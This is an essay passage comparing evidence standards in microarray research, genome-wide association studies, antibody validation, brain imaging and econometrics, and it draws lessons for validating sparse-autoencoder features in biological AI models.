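A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a sample at once. In 2001 a group of biologists proposed MIAME, the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment. It lists what authors must disclose so that others can interpret a result and perhaps reproduce it, but it includes no test of whether the result is true. According to the FGED Society, which is responsible for the list, the critical items include the raw data, the processed data that support the conclusions, and a description of each sample, such as which drug it received and at what dose.

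Journals could enforce MIAME by refusing papers that didn't comply. In 2002 the society persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require it, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review that draws lessons from MIAME for testing drugs for liver damage. In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (2004), Ball, Brazma and colleagues asked journals to also require authors to deposit their data in a public database. Most scientific journals required MIAME by 2009, Brazma reports in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, published that year.

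Compliance lagged behind. In *Who Shares?*, Piwowar (2011) searched two public databases for the data behind 11,603 microarray papers. The share with deposited data rose from under 5% in 2001 to 30–35% in 2007–2009, or about 45% after allowing for datasets the search missed. Authors shared more often when the journal had a stronger policy, but the policies may not have been the cause, since those journals may attract authors who would have shared anyway.

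Requiring disclosure also didn't guarantee that others could repeat an analysis. In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, two teams tried to repeat one table or figure from each of 18 papers published in 2005–2006 in *Nature Genetics*, the journal that had published the MIAME proposal. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies. They couldn't reproduce the other ten, mostly because the data were unavailable. Authors who did deposit data often left something out. *NeuroTransDB*, which describes a database of brain disease studies, reports that as of December 2014 one repository had given most of its Alzheimer's datasets a compliance score of 4 out of 5.

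### A stricter threshold in genetics

Geneticists used to pick a gene that seemed relevant to a disease and test whether some of its variants were more common in patients. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* describes a study of nine variants in 40 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 42 without it. Four variants passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. None would have passed a correction for nine tests, and none replicated in the much larger UK Biobank, where their p-values were between 0.71 and 0.97. A researcher who tests a few SAE features on a few dozen proteins could easily make the same mistake.

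Genome-wide association studies test variants across the whole genome, so they need a much stricter threshold. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains how the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium chose one in 2007. The consortium put the odds that a given variant was really associated with the disease at 1 to 100,000. It assumed that a study would detect half of the real associations, and it wanted odds of 10 to 1 that an association was real if it passed. The threshold $\alpha$ therefore had to satisfy

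$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{0.5}{\alpha} = 10$$

which gives $\alpha = 5 \times 10^{-7}$. The consortium reported 21 associations, and other researchers have since replicated virtually all of them. Geneticists later tightened the threshold to $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

The same calculation works for features. If one feature in 10,000 is relevant to zinc and the other two assumptions stay the same, the threshold is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which happens to equal the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 features.

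Journals could enforce these rules too. *Genetics in psychiatry* recounts an editorial from about 1999 in *Nature Genetics* that asked for large samples, small p-values and associations that made biological sense. *PLOS Genetics* later published its own rules in *Guidelines for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues, 2012).

Compliance is harder to measure here. *A scientometric review of genome-wide association studies* found that 55% of the roughly 90,000 associations listed in a public catalogue by October 2018 met the threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The catalogue also lists weaker results, so the other 45% are not necessarily violations.

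Geneticists also came to treat replication in new samples as the gold standard. But a real association can fail to replicate, as Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008) warn in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* If each of three studies has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all three will succeed only 51% of the time. For the same reason, a single failed replication would be weak evidence against a feature.

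The rules in genetics made claims of association reliable without requiring the same studies to show that a variant causes a disease. This is a good precedent for setting a separate standard of evidence for each wording of a claim, because a field can improve a great deal by making its weaker claims trustworthy.

### Antibodies and the missing target

The closest parallel to an intervention test is a test of research antibodies. A research antibody is supposed to bind one particular protein, so that a biologist can see where the protein is or how much there is. To check this, a laboratory can delete the gene for that protein from some cells, which serve as a null control because the protein cannot be present in them. If the antibody still gives a signal in those cells, it must be binding something else.

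Manufacturers often rely on a cheaper check, comparing the antibody's signal with what biologists already know about the protein. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*, used cells with deleted genes to test 614 commercial antibodies for 65 human proteins. Among the antibodies meant for locating proteins under a microscope, 38% of those that manufacturers recommended on the basis of the cheaper check passed, compared with 16 of the 20 that manufacturers had checked by genetic methods.

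The same comparison for western blots, which separate proteins by size, gave 80% and 89%. So the cheaper check was nearly as good for western blots but much worse for the other use. A zinc feature's match with a protein database is the same kind of evidence as the cheaper check, and nobody can tell in advance how much to trust it.

The stricter test costs about $25,000 per protein, and most antibodies bring in less than $5,000 in total sales, so few manufacturers would pay for it alone. Ayoubi and colleagues instead shared the work with ten companies, which supplied antibodies and agreed on the protocols. The group published every report openly. The results conflicted with the manufacturers' recommendations for 409 antibodies. The companies withdrew 73 of these from sale and changed their recommendations for another 153.

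Guidelines alone seem to have achieved less. An international working group recommended five kinds of antibody validation in 2016. *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples* (Biddle, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 researchers, most of them in the UK, and found that only a third had heard of the guidelines. It also examined 760 papers that used antibodies known to have failed every knockout test. Only 15.8% of these papers presented any validation, although 72% of the surveyed researchers said they had used at least one recommended method.

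These two percentages are not directly comparable, because some of the papers date from long before 2016, the survey asked about methods people had ever used, and researchers sometimes validate an antibody without reporting it. But readers of the other 84% of papers had no way to know whether anyone had validated the antibodies.

### Brain imaging before and after the salmon

Researchers who analyse brain scans divide the brain into thousands of small volumes and test each one for activity. In 2008, *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* told authors to correct their threshold for the number of tests, or to say clearly that they had not. The dead-salmon study made the same point a year later. *Go Figure*, a paper about images in neuroscience, notes that the study's only figure shows the results before correction. Only the text mentions that no activity remained after correction. The study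 argued for using an ordinary statistical correction, but many people now cite it as proof that brain imaging is unreliable.

*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 41% of 241 studies from 2007–2012 reported no formal correction. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* found that 81 of 100 clinical studies reported a correction, though 13 of the 81 didn't specify the method. The two reviews covered different kinds of study, so they don't show how much practice improved or whether the salmon study contributed.

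Other researchers cited a recommendation without following it. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* looked at 225 papers that cited an article on thresholds. Of these, 152 cited it to justify their own threshold, but only 30 of those used the defaults it recommended. None matched both scan settings that its calculations assumed.

### Stated assumptions in econometrics

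Lin and Liu base their proposal on econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would show it. In a 1991 study, the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger estimated how much an extra year of school raises earnings. They used the fact that American school-leaving laws let pupils born early in the year leave with slightly less schooling. Their estimate assumes that the season of a person's birth affects earnings only through schooling. Other economists later found that mothers who give birth in winter differ in age and education from other mothers, which casts doubt on the assumption. They knew to test it because the original argument openly depended on it.

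Lin and Liu say that econometrics made it normal for economists to state their assumptions when they dispute causal claims, although it did not end the disputes. Referees and editors can enforce such a norm. Lin and Liu give no figures on how many economists follow it or whether it made published estimates more accurate, so this precedent shows that a field can adopt the norm but not how much it helps.

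### What helped adoption

| Standard | Main cost to researchers | What they shared | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIAME | Preparing and uploading data | Public databases | Journals |
| Genetic thresholds | Very large samples | Data pooled across groups | Journals |
| Antibody tests | About $25,000 per protein | Protocols, antibodies and results | Manufacturers, by withdrawing products |
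| Corrections in brain imaging | Losing some findings | Analysis software | Journals |
| Assumptions in econometrics | Writing and defending them | Very little | Journals |

A test that is easy to run helps, but the history of brain imaging suggests that it isn't enough. Correcting a threshold takes a few minutes, yet 41% of the surveyed studies didn't report doing it. Genetics had the most demanding requirement in the table and perhaps the best results, because research groups pooled their data to get larger samples than any of them could have collected alone.

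The power to refuse a paper matters most when violations are easy to see. A referee can compare a p-value with $5 \times 10^{-8}$ at a glance, but to check compliance with MIAME, the referee has to open the dataset and work out what is missing. That may be why many authors ignored MIAME even though many journals required it.

Most of these efforts were weakest at giving researchers credit for meeting the standard. One junior researcher told Biddle and colleagues that if an antibody seems to work, "then just go ahead with it". Genetics was again the exception, because researchers who met the threshold got findings that lasted. In immunology, shared names were another form of credit. *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies* describes ten workshops since 1982 that have named over 350 markers on the surface of human cells. Immunologists now use these names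 widely.

### Whether interpretability has the same advantages

Interpretability has one large advantage over antibody research, which is that its tests are cheap to run. Take the version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. One run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each residue. Ablating 10,000 features one at a time, in 1,000 proteins of 300 residues each, would therefore take

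$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 300 \times 2 \times 650{,}000{,}000 \approx 4 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. A graphics processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 11 hours. Hiding four binding residues in each protein, one at a time, would bring this to just under two days. Each feature could also serve as a control for others that are active about as often, so matched controls would need no extra runs. For a model with 40 billion parameters, the 11 hours would become about 28 days, which a laboratory could divide among several processors.

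The remaining effort is mostly people's time, spent choosing suitable controls, finding proteins that distinguish between rival labels, and tracing how an effect reaches the output. A shared project could do much of this work once for everybody, as Ayoubi and colleagues did for antibodies.

The materials for such a project exist for some models. Anyone can download the weights of ESM-2, Evo 2 and Geneformer, and Simon and Zou released their SAEs for ESM-2. But *AI for Biologists*, a review of biological models and their limits, points out that SAEs so far cover only a few protein and genomic models (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026).

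Public benchmarks can also help researchers choose a method. MIB compares methods for locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour or hold a variable, and SAEBench scores SAEs on several measures. But a method's high rank doesn't show that any particular feature it finds is real. In biology, Ayoubi and colleagues found that 67% of recombinant antibodies, which laboratories produce from a known DNA sequence, detected their target in western blots, compared with 27% of an older kind. A biologist should therefore prefer recombinant antibodies, but because a third of them failed, being recombinant doesn't show that a particular antibody works.

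Closed models are the hardest case. When Anthropic clamped a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on the same model. Missing data was the main reason analysts couldn't reproduce the microarray results, and with a closed model the equivalent problem is permanent unless the company gives others access. A company can also retire a model, just as manufacturers had discontinued 16 of the 35 failed antibodies whose use Biddle and colleagues traced. No one can now repeat the experiments that used those 16.

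Antibody researchers use a different test when the strict one is impossible. If deleting a gene would kill the cells, they reduce its activity instead, as *YCharOS open antibody characterisation data* explains. The result is less conclusive because some of the target remains. For a closed model, the company could allow an independent tester to run interventions. If it doesn't, a paper about the model could state that only the developer has tested the claim.

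Many biologists will use features without being able to test them. They will probably choose features the way they choose antibodies. In Biddle and colleagues' survey, 78% of researchers rated previous use in their own laboratory as important when choosing an antibody. The evidence for a feature should therefore be attached to the feature. Every antibody that Ayoubi and colleagues tested has a permanent identifier that links to its report. A feature's identifier could combine the model, the layer, the SAE and the feature's number, and link to a record of the wording its evidence supports and the tests it has failed.

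Cai and colleagues propose something similar for whole models. Each model would come with a statement of its data, design and tests, and a community registry would add independent evaluations and replication results. They want the statements to be machine-readable because AI assistants increasingly run biological models for researchers. An assistant given only the label "zinc-binding site" cannot distinguish an untested feature from a well-tested one.

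### Who could refuse an interpretability paper

Lin and Liu ask three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, to add their protocol to the checklists that authors already complete. None of the three is reported to have agreed. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to check its results.

Conferences would also miss a lot of influential work that is published where no editor can refuse it. Goodfire published its findings on Evo 2 as a research update, Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, and Cammarata made the case for neurons in an essay. Biology journals may be a better place to start, because claims about proteins and cells often end up there and many of their editors have enforced similar rules for 20 years.

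Funders can pay for testing as well as require it. In Biddle and colleagues' survey, more researchers thought it important to fund validation (78%) than to have funders require it (51%).

Lan and colleagues focus on giving researchers credit for checking each other's results, which takes time and brings little prestige. They propose a public platform that would record who contributed each replication, correction or negative result. Researchers could show this record to employers, much as programmers show their contributions to shared software. They acknowledge that the platform depends on users it doesn't yet have.

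### The case for waiting

The best argument against an early standard is that researchers may standardise the wrong measurement. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn make this argument in an essay for Anthropic's interpretability team (*Reflections on Qualitative Research*). They argue that young sciences mostly advance through striking observations. Robert Hooke, for example, saw cells through a microscope long before anyone had a reason to count them. Interpretability is at a similar stage, and researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right concept.

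Olah and Jermyn describe how researchers define a number meant to track some property and measure it carefully, but never establish that it tracks the property. In one of their own examples, a new way of training SAEs looked very promising on the summary statistics, and they found that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features themselves. Similarly, the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues restricted during training scored almost as well as normal ones, so both would have passed a standard built on those scores.

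They also argue that formal tests work best when researchers already know which explanations to compare. A physicist in the 1800s who tested every available theory of why the Sun shines would have missed the right one, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions. Likewise, a matched control rules out only alternatives that somebody has thought of.

For these reasons Olah and Jermyn prefer what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the measurement. But they add that the pattern must not come from somewhere else. For example, some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produce highly structured pictures mainly because the original image has structure.

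The tree of life in Evo 2 is far too orderly to be noise, but it could still come from the DNA alone. Only a comparison with an untrained copy of the model could rule that out, and that comparison is missing. Even a mostly qualitative science therefore needs some null controls, and a standard can require them without reducing findings to a single score.

Checklists can also give false assurance. Most of the brain-imaging papers that cited an article to justify their threshold hadn't followed its recommendations, though readers could easily have assumed from the citation that they had. Lan and colleagues warn about the same risk. Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill in the required section with stock phrases, and want reviewers to judge whether the assumptions and tests have real content. That may help, but reviewers are busy. Requiring authors to release code that reruns the intervention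 would probably work better, because anyone could then check whether the test was real.

The third objection is that standards shut out exploratory work. Someone who has just found a strange direction in a protein model may have a picture, a few examples and no controls. If a journal refused the paper, other researchers might never hear of the direction. This would hurt a small laboratory more than a large company, which can publish on its own website.

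### Small rules that can change

Earlier standards dealt with exploratory work by exempting it or labelling it. When the journal *Comparative and Functional Genomics* made MIAME compulsory, it exempted papers that used a microarray only to pick out one or a few genes for much deeper study. Oliver (2003) announced the rule in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* and called this use a "primary screen". The same exemption would suit a researcher who uses an SAE to choose ten proteins and then tests them in the laboratory. The evidence would come from those tests, so it wouldn't matter much whether the model used the feature.

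The 2008 imaging guidelines let authors report an uncorrected threshold if they labelled it clearly. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* found that the few meta-analyses with uncorrected thresholds often dealt with uncommon conditions, for which there may be too little data to pass a correction. A rule that rejected those papers would have removed most of what researchers could report about patients with these conditions.

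Limiting the wording does the same for interpretability. The researcher with the strange direction could publish the picture and say which proteins activate it and that nobody has tested whether the model uses the direction. Lin and Liu's reply to the complaint that standards are premature also applies here. Under their protocol, authors state only the assumptions their own methods already require, so it doesn't commit the field to any theory of what a feature is.

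Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision, and they say nobody should trust an auditing system until researchers have tried it out and refined it. Genetics and brain imaging both revised their rules this way. Geneticists made their threshold ten times stricter after 2007. In the early 2010s, over 80% of brain-scan meta-analyses controlled the false discovery rate. A 2016 paper recommended instead controlling the chance of any false finding among clusters of neighbouring volumes, and most researchers in that area switched.

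A first version for interpretability could therefore be short. A biology journal could require authors to use one of the permitted wordings in the abstract, identify the exact feature, and release whatever others need to repeat the test. It could leave out numerical thresholds until a shared project has ablated enough features to show how much effect irrelevant ones usually have. The geneticists based their calculation on an estimate of how many variants were likely to matter, and nobody has a comparable estimate for the features of a protein model.
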